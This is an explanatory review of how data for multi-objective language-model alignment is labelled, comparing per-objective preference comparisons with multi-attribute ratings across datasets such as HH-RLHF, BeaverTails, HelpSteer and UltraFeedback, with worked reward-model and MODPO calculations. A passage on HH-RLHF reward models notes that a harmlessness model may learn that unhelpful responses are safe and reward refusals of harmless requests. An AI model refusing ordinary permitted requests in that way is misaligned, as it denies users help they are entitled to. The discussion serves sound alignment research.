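# Separate preference labels or multi-attribute ratings: what data multi-objective alignment needs

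## Two ways to label data for several objectives

Developers usually finish training a language model with a stage in which the model writes responses to prompts, annotators judge their quality, and further training makes the favoured kind of response more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In multi-objective alignment, the developer wants to increase several properties, called objectives, at once. These are most often helpfulness (how well a response does what the user asked) and harmlessness (whether it avoids causing or enabling harm).

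Training a model on several objectives requires judgements that distinguish between them, and researchers disagree about how to collect these judgements. Some ask annotators to compare responses on one named objective at a time. Others ask annotators to score each response on several attributes. An attribute is any property of a response that an annotator scores, whether or not training later tries to increase it. A third group collects only overall preferences, where annotators judge which response is better without being given an objective, and works out the attributes afterwards.

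*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows the difference between these approaches clearly. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B gives a full, well-organized answer. B is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the prompt asks, but A is plainly safer. Two responses form a discordant pair when each is better than the other on a different objective.

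An overall preference label for this pair records one fact, presumably that the annotator chose A, and doesn't show that B was better at anything. Per-objective labels record that B beats A on helpfulness and that A beats B on harmlessness. Multi-attribute ratings record four numbers. In a made-up example on a scale from 0 to 4, an annotator gives A a 1 for helpfulness and a 4 for harmlessness, and gives B a 4 and a 0. Subtracting these ratings recovers both comparisons and also gives the size of each gap, but the two comparisons aren't enough to recover the ratings.

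But ratings cover only the attributes on the form. For *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had annotators score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Harmlessness is not on that list, so the main difference between A and B would not get its own score.

### From labels to rewards

Annotators cannot judge every response a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. Comparisons and ratings require different fitting procedures.

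For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y1 to response y2 as

P(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r(y) is the reward of response y to the prompt in question. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r so that the labels in the dataset become probable, by minimising the average of

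loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred response) − r(other response)).

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower. With per-objective labels, the developer runs this procedure once for each objective and gets one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

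The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any function of the prompt to r therefore leaves the fit unchanged. The rewards rank responses to the same prompt, but a reward of 3 on one prompt cannot be compared with a reward of 2 on another. A single comparison also does not record how much better the preferred response is, so the model can learn the size of a gap only from how consistently annotators choose across many similar pairs.

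Ratings allow plain regression. The reward model outputs one number for each attribute, and training minimises the squared distance between these outputs and the annotator's scores:

loss = (r1(y) − score1)² + … + (rK(y) − scoreK)²

for K attributes. If the model predicts 3 and 1 for response B where the annotator gave 4 and 0, the loss is 2. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues implement this with a single shared network: a linear layer turns the network's representation of the last token of the response into five scores. The fit needs no second response, and the outputs are in points on the rating scale, so they can be compared across prompts. That last advantage holds only if annotators use the scale consistently. An annotator who is always one point too harsh shifts every score they give, while the same harshness cancels out when they compare two responses.

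People often convert ratings into comparisons before training. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object that a pair scored 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3, and that nobody has justified discarding the size of the gap. How informative the gap is depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that would recur if other annotators scored the same responses. If a second annotator would have given 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 3, the one-point gap was mostly noise, but the conversion still turns it into a full preference label.

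Some datasets mix the two kinds of label. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues had annotators compare responses on harmlessness and also mark each response as safe or unsafe. They then fit a "cost model", which is a reward model with the sign reversed. Its loss adds to the Bradley-Terry loss a term that pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The extra term makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses on every prompt, which comparisons alone cannot do.

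### Weights and the Pareto front

Training needs some way to act on several rewards at once. The standard way is a weighted sum, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, write as

r(y) = w1·r1(y) + w2·r2(y) + … + wK·rK(y)

with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The developer then trains the language model to maximise this sum, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

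Take the serial-killer prompt again and suppose that the reward models give A a helpfulness of −1 and a harmlessness of 2, and give B a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −3. If w is the weight on harmlessness, A scores −1 + 3w and B scores 2 − 5w. The two lines cross at w = 0.375. Below that weight training favours the instructions for murder, and above it training favours the refusal. Had B been ahead on both objectives, it would have won at every weight. So the choice of weights changes the winner only on discordant pairs, and these are where labels for separate objectives earn their keep. A dataset that contains few of them, or that labels them wrongly, says little about the trade-off however large it is. (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the same criterion: two objectives conflict on a pair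 when their labels differ.)

The meaning of a weight also depends on the labels. A Bradley-Terry reward is measured in log-odds of an annotator's choice, so if annotators disagree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the fitted gaps in harmlessness shrink and equal weights will favour helpfulness. With regression, an attribute on which nearly all responses get the same score hardly changes the sum from one response to another, whatever its importance. Coherence in *HelpSteer2* comes close to this, averaging 3.64 out of 4.

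Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid, since safety should count for a lot on a dangerous prompt and for little on a maths problem. They train a small network that sets the weights from the prompt, and Liu and colleagues do something similar. *Safe RLHF* instead treats harmlessness as a constraint. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score under a threshold, and adjusts the penalty on that score during training. All these methods still need a separate reward for each objective.

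No single set of weights suits everyone, so researchers often train a family of models and compare them. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no objective can be improved without loss on another. Suppose model A scores 80 on helpfulness and 50 on harmlessness, model B scores 60 and 70, and model C scores 55 and 60. Model C is off the front because B beats it on both objectives. A and B are on the front, and the choice between them depends on priorities. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace an approximate front by training one model for each of a range of weights. Their method accepts both comparisons of responses and annotations of single responses, but at least one objective must have comparisons. It trains the language model directly on those comparisons, without the usual reinforcement learning step, and uses reward models for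 the other objectives.

### Three data layouts

Public datasets for several objectives mostly follow one of three layouts.

In layout (a), each objective has its own prompts and responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced the standard example, HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful response at each step. In another set, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The dataset has about 160,000 annotated samples, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses it for one of its two tasks. The serial-killer pair would appear in the second set, where its only label would mark B as more harmful, and no annotator would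 record that B was more helpful. The helpfulness reward model would have to extrapolate to such prompts from ordinary requests for help, so the discordance would exist only as a disagreement between two models' predictions.

In layout (b), annotators compare the same pair of responses once for each objective. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 166,800 response pairs labelled this way, along with overall preferences for which annotators weighed the two objectives against each other themselves. Discordant pairs can be identified directly in this layout because their two labels favor different responses. Liu and colleagues use the same layout in their formal definition of a multi-objective dataset, where each example consists of a prompt, two responses, and one binary label per objective.

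In layout (c), one annotator scores each response on all the attributes. *HelpSteer* is the simplest case, with only one annotator per response and each response scored independently. Two responses to the same prompt form a discordant pair when one scores higher on one attribute and lower on another.

### Three choices inside one contrast

Discussions of "separate preferences" against "multi-attribute ratings" usually have layout (a) or (b) in mind on one side and layout (c) on the other. That contrast bundles together three decisions which a developer could make independently:

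- whether all objectives share the same responses;
- whether a label is a comparison or a rating;
- whether one annotator judges all the attributes in one sitting.

Some existing datasets combine features of separate preference labels and multi-attribute ratings. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each *BeaverTails* annotator rank the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so separate comparisons can come from one person in one sitting. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to rate responses in four assessments, one per attribute, which shows that ratings for different attributes can be collected separately.

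| Dataset | Same responses for all objectives? | Kind of label | All attributes in one sitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | Comparison | No |
| *BeaverTails* | Yes | Comparison, by ranking | Yes |
| *HelpSteer* | Yes | Rating of each response alone | Yes |
| *HelpSteer2* | Yes | Rating of two responses in sequence | Yes |
| *UltraFeedback* | Yes | Rating of four responses together | No |

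Comparing and rating can overlap, because annotators can compare responses as they rate them. Wang and colleagues had annotators for *HelpSteer2* score two responses to a prompt one after the other, because this made the scores better calibrated, meaning that a much better response should get a much higher score. Ratings for different objectives can also cover different responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues fit their regression to 19 objectives from eight datasets, each with its own responses and attributes. Vu and colleagues take their objectives from PKU-SafeRLHF, *UltraFeedback* and *HelpSteer*, and turn them all into comparisons on one objective at a time, regardless of how the original annotators worked.

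The bundling matters because an effect of one decision is easily mistaken for an effect of another. Suppose that helpfulness and correctness scores in a rating dataset rise and fall almost together. The rating format could be the cause, but so could halo, where an annotator's general impression of a response raises or lowers its scores on every attribute. Halo can occur whenever one person judges everything at once, whether by ranking or by rating. The two qualities may also really go together in the responses, since a wrong answer seldom helps anybody. Cui and colleagues met the same difficulty when their attribute scores trained a reward model that did better on one benchmark than a model trained on overall scores. GPT-4 had also seen four responses at a time for the attribute scores and only one for the overall scores, so they offer both the type of score and the number of responses seen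 together as possible explanations.

### What the choice turns on

The two approaches count annotation costs differently. Vu and colleagues count one unit for each objective on which a pair is labelled, so the total rises in proportion to the number of objectives. Wang and colleagues, in *HelpSteer*, instead consider the number of responses per prompt. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of that number, while the number of responses to rate grows only in proportion to it. Neither count measures the annotator's time, much of which may go on reading the responses.

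Annotation errors can also be shared, meaning that they shift two or more attribute scores in the same direction. The halo effect is one source. Such an error can make one response in a discordant pair look better on every attribute, removing the evidence that multi-objective training depends on. How large are shared errors, and does splitting the attributes between annotators or sittings reduce them enough to justify the expense?

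Asking about each objective separately may also fail to produce independent labels. An annotator asked only about harmlessness can still be swayed by how useful a response is, and the harmlessness and usefulness labels may then both record the same overall preference. This applies to both human and AI annotators, and it may depend heavily on the attributes. Verbosity, for example, is presumably easier to judge in isolation than honesty.

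Finally, a flaw in the labels may or may not carry over to a model trained on them. A fair test would train models on sets of labels that cost the same and differ in only one of the three decisions, then compare the models' Pareto fronts using judgements that do not share the training labels' flaws.

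## The case for a separate preference dataset for each objective

Researchers who favour per-objective labels usually start from the annotator's task. Someone who has to say which of two responses is better overall must decide how much the safety of a refusal is worth against the usefulness of a full answer, and two careful people can settle that differently without either making a mistake. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues blame this ambiguity for biases and inconsistencies in combined labels. Annotators who take one question at a time never have to weigh safety against usefulness. (Dai and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF*, found that annotators also agreed with one another more often this way.)

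Separate datasets also let the developer choose prompts and annotators for each objective. Two responses to a request for a cover letter rarely differ in harmfulness, so comparing them for harmlessness is mostly wasted effort. Prompts written to provoke harm produce far more pairs that differ. As for annotators, nurses could compare medical answers for accuracy, and people who have agreed to read disturbing material could judge harmlessness. Anthropic matched annotators to tasks to a limited extent for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It warned the crowdworkers who tried to elicit harmful responses that they might see upsetting content, and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

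Separate datasets can also be reused. To add an objective, a developer can collect a new dataset, train another reward model and add a term to the weighted sum, without changing the old labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its starting models on human helpfulness comparisons alone and then obtained the harmlessness labels from an AI annotator. Companies can also use each other's labels. For its *Llama 2* language models (2023), Meta added Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons to the training data for its safety reward model.

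### How developers collected the labels

HH-RLHF is the standard example of layout (a). Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters, and saw two candidate responses at each step. The public release has roughly 160,000 comparisons for training and 8,500 for testing. The instructions were looser than "one clear question" suggests. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more "helpful and honest" response, which combines two properties, and Anthropic mostly let them interpret the terms themselves.

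In the helpfulness half of the dataset, picking the more helpful response at each step also tended to improve the conversation, while in the other half, picking the more harmful one made it deteriorate. Anthropic chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but concedes that it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour and suspects that it causes subtle problems in training.

Meta likewise collected helpfulness and safety data separately for *Llama 2* and trained a reward model for each objective. After extensive experimentation, it included data from both objectives in each model's training set. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal share sampled from Meta's safety data and open-source datasets. The safety model's data was 90% safety and harmlessness comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons.

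*BeaverTails* uses layout (b). Ji and colleagues took red-team prompts, which people had written to draw out harmful responses, and had a small open model called Alpaca-7B write several responses to each. More than 70 annotators then worked in two stages:

1. They checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category.
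2. They saw one prompt with several responses and the safety marks, and ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

A fixed rule placed every safe response above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. So when a comparison pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, the harmlessness label adds no judgement beyond those made in the first stage. The larger of two releases has 361,903 comparisons for each objective, covering 99,734 distinct prompt-response pairs from 16,851 prompts. *Safe RLHF*, a related project, uses the same kinds of label, and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has the same layout.

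Ji and colleagues also checked whether the two sets of labels had produced two different rewards. They trained a helpfulness reward model on the smaller release, which has 30,144 comparisons per objective, and found no significant correlation between its scores and the safety labels. This may show that the labels separated the two objectives, but it could also mean that annotators marked harmful responses down a little when judging helpfulness. On a red-team prompt, a response that complies is usually more helpful in the narrow sense, so annotators who ignored harm should have ranked unsafe responses somewhat higher for helpfulness.

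### What the training methods consume

Multi-objective RLHF is the most direct way to use such labels. It trains the language model on a weighted sum of rewards, one per objective, so each new set of weights requires a new training run. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed 11 runs and about 102 hours of GPU time to cover 11 settings of two weights with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement learning stage uses only the reward models' scores, so it works equally well whether those models were fitted to comparisons, ratings or something else.

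Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, reduces the number of training runs. The developer trains one language model per objective, each with a single reward, and then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpfulness model and 0.6 in the harmlessness model, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.3. The models must share an architecture and a starting point. Lee and colleagues spent 18.5 GPU hours on this method, after which further trade-offs required almost no extra compute. They object that averaging alone produces the intermediate models, with no training to check that those models are any good. Rewarded soups is the method best suited to layout (a), since no training run combines two objectives.

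Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, does not use reinforcement learning. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. MODPO's loss shows exactly which labels the method needs.

### Deriving the MODPO loss

Suppose there are two objectives, helpfulness with reward rh and weight wh, and harmlessness with reward rs and weight ws. Write R(y) = wh·rh(y) + ws·rs(y) for the weighted sum. Let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training should maximise the average of

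R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)),

where β sets the price of drifting away from the starting model. This problem has a known exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The best model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the sum of π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

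R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible responses. But Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. For two responses A and B,

R(B) − R(A) = β·D, where D = log(π*(B)/π0(B)) − log(π*(A)/π0(A)).

D measures how far training has shifted the odds towards B, and a negative D means a shift towards A. The left side is also wh·[rh(B) − rh(A)] + ws·[rs(B) − rs(A)]. Solving for the helpfulness gap gives

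rh(B) − rh(A) = (β·D − ws·[rs(B) − rs(A)]) / wh.

The Bradley-Terry model turns a helpfulness gap into the probability that an annotator finds B more helpful, namely sigmoid(rh(B) − rh(A)). Substituting the right-hand side removes the helpfulness reward from the formula altogether. Two replacements then make the formula usable: the model in training stands in for π*, and a fitted reward model stands in for the true rs. For a comparison in which the annotator found B more helpful, the loss is

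loss = −log sigmoid((β·D − ws·[rs(B) − rs(A)]) / wh).

With ws = 0 and wh = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss. Zhou and colleagues call the extra term a margin.

In the serial-killer pair, with the same made-up rewards, the refusal A has a helpfulness of −1 and a harmlessness of 2, and the full answer B has 2 and −3. The harmlessness gap rs(B) − rs(A) is therefore −5. D is 0 before training, so with both weights at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the expression inside the sigmoid is (0 + 2.5)/0.5 = 5. The formula then predicts that annotators will find B more helpful 99.3% of the time, and the loss on a label for B is only 0.007.

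That prediction is too confident. The true helpfulness gap is 3, so over many pairs like this one annotators choose B about 95% of the time. Each of the rare labels for A has a loss of 5.0, so the average loss is 0.24. The average is lowest, at 0.19, when the expression inside the sigmoid equals 3. That requires 0.1·D + 2.5 = 1.5, so D = −10, and training lowers the odds of B against A by a factor of about 22,000. The model learns to refuse even though nearly all the helpfulness labels favour the harmful answer, because the margin more than accounts for those labels. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the same calculation gives D = 14, and training favours B.

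The calculation depends on annotators sometimes choosing A. If they always chose B, raising D would always lower the loss, so training would keep raising it and the margin would only delay this. A smaller problem is that the formula divides by wh, so it breaks down when helpfulness gets zero weight. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by training the harmlessness reward model as a language model, which can then serve as that end point of the front.

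### One preference dataset is enough

Only one objective in this derivation needed comparisons. The harmlessness labels entered through rs, which can be any reward model, including one that someone else has trained and published. The formal definition from Liu and colleagues is stricter because it requires a label for every objective on every pair.

Zhou and colleagues put the looser requirement to use on long-form question answering. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, has one set of overall preferences and three sets of error labels. Annotators had marked the stretches of text that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, those with wrong or unverifiable facts, and those with missing information. Public reward models trained on these labels supplied the margins. The relevance and factuality models give +1 for each part of a sentence without an error and −1 for each part with one, while the completeness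 model gives a continuous score. The main runs combined the preference set with one kind of error at a time, and a further experiment combined it with relevance and factuality together. (They left completeness out of that run because a model can improve both completeness and factuality by copying passages from the source text, which would have reduced three objectives to about two.)

They also show how to train without real preferences, by labelling pairs at random. Random labels imply a reward gap of zero, so the loss is lowest when β·D equals the weighted gap from the reward models. Those reward models alone then determine the result. One of their three-objective runs used only the error labels in this way.

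MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF on the question-answering task and used 9.4 GPU hours per model, compared with 34.0 for multi-objective RLHF. The scores came from the same reward models that guided training, so they show that MODPO optimises those models well but are weak evidence of what readers would think of the answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test by relabelling 10,000 *BeaverTails* examples with two public reward models and treating those models as the truth. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. It was better than those of two other methods: a version of rewarded soups that trains one model on each set of comparisons with DPO, and a simpler method that mixes the two sets and weights their losses.

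Both tasks used datasets in which annotators had judged the same responses on every objective. The margin reward models therefore scored text similar to their training data. In principle, a developer could combine a preference set from one source with a reward model from another, but these experiments didn't test this with dissimilar data.

### What recent methods assume

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly start from reward models and do not specify where those come from. Lee and colleagues train a single language model to adjust its responses to weights given in the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). Training takes 8.95 GPU hours and requires a score for every response on every objective, which existing public models provide. The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers were trained on the two halves of HH-RLHF. The humour scorer is a classifier that separates humorous text from other text.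 Using it avoided the need for new labels, but it also meant that the humour objective in practice rewards short, casual replies.

| Method | Labels or scores needed | Training runs of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | A reward model for each objective | One per set of weights |
| Rewarded soups | A reward model for each objective | One per objective |
| MODPO | Comparisons on one objective, reward models for the others | One per set of weights |
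| Lee and colleagues | A reward model for each objective | One |

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't strictly follow their own definition of the data. They train four reward models on the attributes of *UltraFeedback* and use existing public reward models for their other tasks. Their method also needs rewards that are comparable across objectives, which per-objective comparisons can't supply. To learn which weights suit a prompt, they use every reward model to score the response that annotators preferred overall, then give the largest weight to the objective with the highest score. Suppose helpfulness and one other objective have equal scores and so get weights of 50% each. Adding 2 to every helpfulness reward on that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, because a Bradley-Terry fit uses only differences, but at the method's simplest setting it would change the weights to 88%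 and 12%. Ratings suit this step better because they have a fixed scale.

Some new work still depends on per-objective comparisons. Vu and colleagues (2026) choose which pair to label next and on which objective. This makes sense only if annotators can judge a pair on one objective at a time.

### Reward models on the other objective's prompts

Layout (a) is most open to criticism because all these methods need a score on every objective for each response they train on. With HH-RLHF, the helpfulness reward model learns from ordinary requests and the harmlessness model learns from attempts to elicit harmful responses, but both models have to score responses to both kinds of prompt.

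Errors of this kind can reverse the outcome of training. In the worked example, the harmlessness gap between the two responses was 5, and at equal weights the model learned to refuse, with D = −10. If the harmlessness reward model had not been trained on such responses and estimated the gap as 1, D would be +10 and the model would learn to give the full answer, even with every helpfulness label correct.

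Anthropic reports that a reward model trained mainly on one of its two datasets does much worse than chance on the other. This seems to confirm the worry, although some of the disagreement is expected. When someone asks for help with a robbery, the more helpful response is often the more harmful one, so a sound helpfulness model should disagree with the harmlessness labels there. The harmlessness model's poor score on the helpfulness data is more worrying. Two responses to an ordinary request are usually both harmless, so a model that had learned only about harm should pick the more helpful one about half the time. If it does much worse, it has presumably learned that unhelpful responses are safe, and it will reward refusals of harmless requests. Helpfulness labels on the attack conversations would show how much of the helpfulness model's poor score comes from real conflict between the objectives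 and how much from bad extrapolation, but HH-RLHF has none.

Anthropic's remedy was to train one reward model on both datasets. It found that larger reward models did better on both kinds of comparison and were less sensitive to the exact proportions of the two datasets. But a combined reward model outputs a single number, so the data fixes the trade-off and the developer can't change how the objectives are weighted afterwards. That flexibility was a large part of the reason for keeping the objectives separate. Meta's mixtures are a milder version of the same remedy. When 10% of the safety model's comparisons are about helpfulness, its training includes ordinary requests, but the labels on them record which response is more helpful, not which is safer, so the model's score on such requests partly measures helpfulness.

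The problem persists in current work. Lee and colleagues also use their HH-RLHF reward models on *BeaverTails*, where all the prompts come from red-teaming, so a helpfulness model trained on ordinary requests scores responses to provocations. They did rescore the finished responses with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead of the others, but a competing method that had trained well under the original reward models collapsed, so gains under one set of reward models need not carry over to another. Even their own method's lead is weaker evidence than new human labels would provide, because the second set of scores also came from reward models.

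Supporters of separate labels can answer that the objection applies only to layout (a). In layout (b), annotators judge every response on both objectives, so both reward models learn from the same text. This answer holds only for the prompts in the dataset. *BeaverTails* contains only provocative prompts, so a reward model trained on its helpfulness labels sees no examples of requests such as writing a cover letter.

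The answer also gives up some of the original case. If both objectives share their prompts, the developer can't choose prompts to suit one of them, and will pay for many harmlessness comparisons between harmless responses once the dataset includes ordinary requests. To add an objective, the developer must either have annotators reread the old pairs or collect new data for that objective alone, in which case the new reward model has to extrapolate just as it would in layout (a). Both layouts let the developer ask one clear question per comparison and use specialists. The ability to choose prompts for each objective and add objectives cheaply comes mainly with layout (a), which requires the developer to trust each reward model on prompts where nobody has checked it.

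## The case for rating each response on several attributes

Supporters of multi-attribute ratings can claim the main strength of layout (b), because annotators judge the same responses on every objective. Researchers can then measure how often two attributes rise and fall together, which is impossible with HH-RLHF.

Collecting several ratings at once also reduces the amount of reading. Prompts in *HelpSteer* average about 2,500 characters and responses about 500, because many prompts include a document to summarise or search. One annotator can read both and give five scores, while five annotators with one attribute each would all have to read the same 3,000 characters. Ratings also provide many comparisons when a prompt has several responses, since four ratings on an attribute imply up to six comparisons. Cui and colleagues obtained about 340,000 comparisons from *UltraFeedback*'s 64,000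 prompts this way.

Scores record degree as well as order, and this information can survive the conversion to comparisons. Cui and colleagues kept it by adding a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin grows with the gap between the two scores and never exceeds 1:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred response) − r(other response) − m)

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.37 when the margin m is 0.2 and 0.69 when m is 1. Training therefore pushes the rewards further apart on pairs with a large rating gap. But a five-point scale is coarse, so many pairs tie. When Wang and colleagues converted the training part of *HelpSteer2* into comparisons on helpfulness, they discarded ties and kept 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs. Annotators who had to choose would have ranked the discarded pairs too, though perhaps often at random.

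The last argument is that an overall preference doesn't show why a response was preferred. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues object that public preference datasets don't specify what makes one response more helpful than another. If longer responses usually win, a reward model may learn to favour length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues imagine a reward that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer would need to see the two parts separately to detect the problem and remove the length part. Supporters argue that a reward model trained with explicit verbosity scores can learn to tell length from quality.

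### How NVIDIA built *HelpSteer* and *HelpSteer2*

*HelpSteer* grew out of trouble with an earlier list of attributes. NVIDIA's researchers had trained models on Open Assistant, for which volunteers rated responses on quality, creativity and humour. The resulting models were mostly helpful but sometimes wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or long-winded. They also did poorly on tasks with a reference text, such as summarising, which may have appealed less to volunteers. For the new dataset, annotators scored five attributes from 0 to 4:

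- helpfulness, as an overall judgement;
- correctness, meaning that the response includes all the pertinent facts and no errors;
- coherence, meaning consistency and clarity;
- complexity, meaning how much expertise someone would need to write the response;
- verbosity, meaning the amount of detail.

The labelling company Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and the rest came from templates. One NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters generated four responses to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the responses. They first had to pass an English assessment and take a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Reviewers checked every annotation at least twice, and 37,120 rated responses remained after filtering.

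For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues lightened the annotators' load by cutting the responses per prompt from four to two, which annotators rated in sequence. At least three people, rather than one, rated each response. If their helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people rated it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed best. This removes careless ratings, but it also removes honest minority opinions and makes the remaining scores look more reliable.

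Wang and colleagues also clarified the guidelines for cases on which early annotators had disagreed, such as whether coherence covers consistency with earlier turns of the conversation, or how to score helpfulness when the request is unclear. Scale AI dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. The final dataset has 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts, and each response took considerably more labour to rate than one in *HelpSteer*.

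The text is also more varied. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and about 29% have several turns. Models of several sizes and generations wrote most of the responses, and people wrote 5.9% of them. Wang and colleagues excluded prompts containing code because their annotators weren't qualified to judge the answers.

### How *UltraFeedback* used GPT-4

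Cui and colleagues replaced the human annotators with GPT-4. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had four randomly chosen models from a pool of 17 answer each one. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, which tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality. This makes a reward model less likely to learn to score style instead of quality.

For *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each level, and gave a reason for each score. It rated all four responses to a prompt together, which Cui and colleagues expected to make the scores more consistent. GPT-4 probably judged each attribute in a separate call, since the paper describes four separate assessments and the one template it prints covers only instruction following, but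 this isn't explicit in the paper. If so, *UltraFeedback* lost the advantage of reading each response only once, though that advantage matters less for a model than for human annotators.

For a question about the best time to take vitamin D, GPT-4 gave the four responses 3, 4, 5 and 5 for instruction following. It marked the first two down for lacking detail, which is arguably a matter of helpfulness.

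| | *HelpSteer* | *HelpSteer2* | *UltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,459 | 10,681 | 63,967 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Annotators per response | One person | At least three people | GPT-4 |
| Attributes | 5, scored 0 to 4 | 5, scored 0 to 4 | 4, scored 1 to 5 |

### Asking a model for particular scores

SteerLM, a training method from 2023, puts attribute scores into the prompt. The developer first trains a model to predict the scores, and uses it to label a large collection of responses that nobody has rated. The language model then learns to write each response from the prompt together with its predicted scores. After training, a user can request any combination of scores. For *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues trained a predictor with nine outputs, five from their own dataset and four from Open Assistant. They then requested 4 on everything except creativity,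 humour and toxicity, which they set to 0. (SteerLM has an optional last step of further training on the model's own best responses, which they dropped because it gained little.)

Training of this kind never checks whether the responses actually have the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced alongside *HelpSteer2*, adds such a check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(response | prompt, scores) ∝ P(scores | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

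The last factor is the probability that an ordinary language model writes the response, and the factor before it is the reward model's probability that the response has the requested scores. Suppose the ordinary model writes a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and the reward model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 of having the requested scores. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the ideal model would write the short answer 60% of the time (0.12 out of a total of 0.20). SteerLM 2.0 samples ten responses to each prompt and trains the model towards the ideal proportions.

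However, some requested combinations of ratings have no good response. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no response comes close to that combination, SteerLM's output may be unpredictable.

Their alternative, Directional Preference Alignment, has the user specify a trade-off instead of target scores. With two attributes, the trade-off is a pair of weights v1 and v2 whose squares add up to one, and the reward is

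R(y) = v1·helpfulness(y) + v2·verbosity(y).

v2 can be negative, unlike the weights in the usual sum. Suppose response A scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and response B scores 60 and 40. With weights of 1 and 0, A wins by 70 to 60. With 0.8 and −0.6, B wins by 24 to 20. One of the responses a model can write always has the highest reward, so no request is impossible.

To train the model, Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled prompts and pairs of weights, generated 16 responses for each combination and kept the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned the language model on the responses they had kept, with the weights written into its instructions, and repeated the process for four rounds. In the first round, they used a SteerLM model to generate the responses because the starting model couldn't follow such instructions.

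When scored by their reward model, the result offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM or ordinary DPO. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the result still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. They suspect that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo score responses differently.

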